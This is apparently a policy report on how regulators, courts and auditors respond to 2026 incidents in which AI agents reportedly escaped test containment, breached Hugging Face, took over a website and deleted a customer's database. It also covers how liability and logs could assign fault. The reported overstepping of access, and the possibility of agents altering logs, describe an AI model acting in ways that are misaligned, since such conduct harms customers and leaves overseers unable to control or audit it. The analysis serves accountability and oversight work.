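By September the European Commission was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents but the Commission found them insufficient.

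Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not accidental escapes. The Commission might instead treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly.

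A legal non-profit sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. The suit relies on another state law, in force since January, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the same rule applied to the deleted database, the agent's maker could not blame the agent, but it could still blame the containment tool or the customer's policy.

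California itself sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab faces. The state also alleged that OpenAI had answered its September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

### Whether outside checks inspect containment

In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer could not have learned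 that from Anthropic's documentation. But METR was judging an argument about risk and did not try to break the sandbox that customers use.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the voluntary White House accord. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. The six include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Microsoft and Apple, which make the main desktop operating systems, are not among them.

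Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will probably check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If so, they will cover containment only as far as the framework does.

| Outside check | Main subject | Does it inspect containment? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Partly, through evidence on monitoring |
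| OpenAI's on-site assessors | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Possibly, depending on what they agree to examine |
| White House accord | Internal controls at six companies | Unknown until the standards appear |
| Illinois audits | Large AI developers | Probably only as far as their frameworks do |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software, including hypervisors and container runtimes | Yes, but not the customer's policy |

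The assessors in the second row come from METR and three other organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI has set out rules for them on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. These arrangements could give outsiders a much better view than a published report does, but OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily. Anthropic has similarly given METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate its test incidents, under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks.

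None of these checks would show whether the German company's agent could reach its database, because that depends on the company's settings as well as the software. To find out, someone would have to test the complete installation by attacking it, including the exceptions the company's staff had granted.

### One owner or several

If one company supplied the agent, operating system and containment tool, the German company would know whom to sue. The supplier could blame no one except the customer, and it could fix a fault anywhere in the system without negotiating. Apple made a related argument when it warned the Commission that outside vetting would split responsibility.

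Anthropic's incidents support this argument. Two companies shared responsibility for the tests, and neither made sure the internet connection was closed. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic said both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have relied on the other to do it.

OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite, since it ran its own models in its own test environments and still missed the attack on Hugging Face. A company that runs both the model and the environment also holds nearly all the evidence about its own mistakes. Hugging Face could challenge the impression that all was well because it had its own systems and records.

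It would probably be better if the company that compensates the customer did not also control all the evidence. One supplier, perhaps the agent's maker, could agree to compensate the customer for any failure of the boundary and then recover the money from whichever other supplier was at fault. The customer would then have only one company to claim against. The Product Liability Directive already gives private individuals something close to this. A different company could run the enforcement point or hold its logs.

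The supplier that pays first would take on the risk that another supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to pay, so it would raise its prices to match. It would also want a say in which tools the customer used. A small containment company probably could not afford to promise to pay first.

### What the logs have to show

To assign fault for the deleted database, an investigator has to work out where the boundary gave way.

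| What the records show | Who probably has to answer |
|---|---|
| The policy allowed the agent to change the database | Whoever wrote the policy, or the supplier if it was a default setting |
| The policy forbade it, but the tool allowed it | The tool's supplier |
| The tool passed the right rule to the operating system, which did not apply it | The operating-system maker |
| A vendor's model approved an exception | The model vendor, unless the customer had accepted that risk |
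| An employee approved an exception | The customer, unless the request was misleading |

No single log can distinguish all of these. The agent's log should contain the user's request, the web page the agent read and the command it proposed. The containment tool has to record its decision, the rule behind it and the version of the policy, because somebody may edit the policy after the attack. The operating system's log shows which process changed the file or opened the connection. If the tool's log records a connection as blocked but the operating system's log shows that it opened, the tool's log alone would make its supplier look blameless. The records also need accurate times and a shared identifier for each action so that the investigator can match them.

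Each supplier can keep its own log, but the customer needs a copy, made as events happen, on a system that neither the agent nor the suppliers can change. An agent with administrator access, like the ones inside OpenAI's systems, might be able to alter any record stored there. A log like Airlock's would protect the record of earlier events. If Microsoft's enforcement were in dispute, the customer would be wise not to keep its only copy on Microsoft's cloud.

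The logs must also last until an incident is discovered. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but this rule would seldom apply to a coding agent. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a company that deleted its logs after six might have had nothing left to examine. Keeping logs longer increases privacy and security risks, because they can contain passwords, private messages and a detailed account of what employees did.

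If a supplier holds the only record, the customer's rights depend on where and how it sues. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A business that the Directive does not cover has to rely on ordinary court procedure or its contract. Before it signed, the German company could have asked for a right to the raw logs within a few days of an incident and a promise that the supplier would preserve them until any dispute was over.
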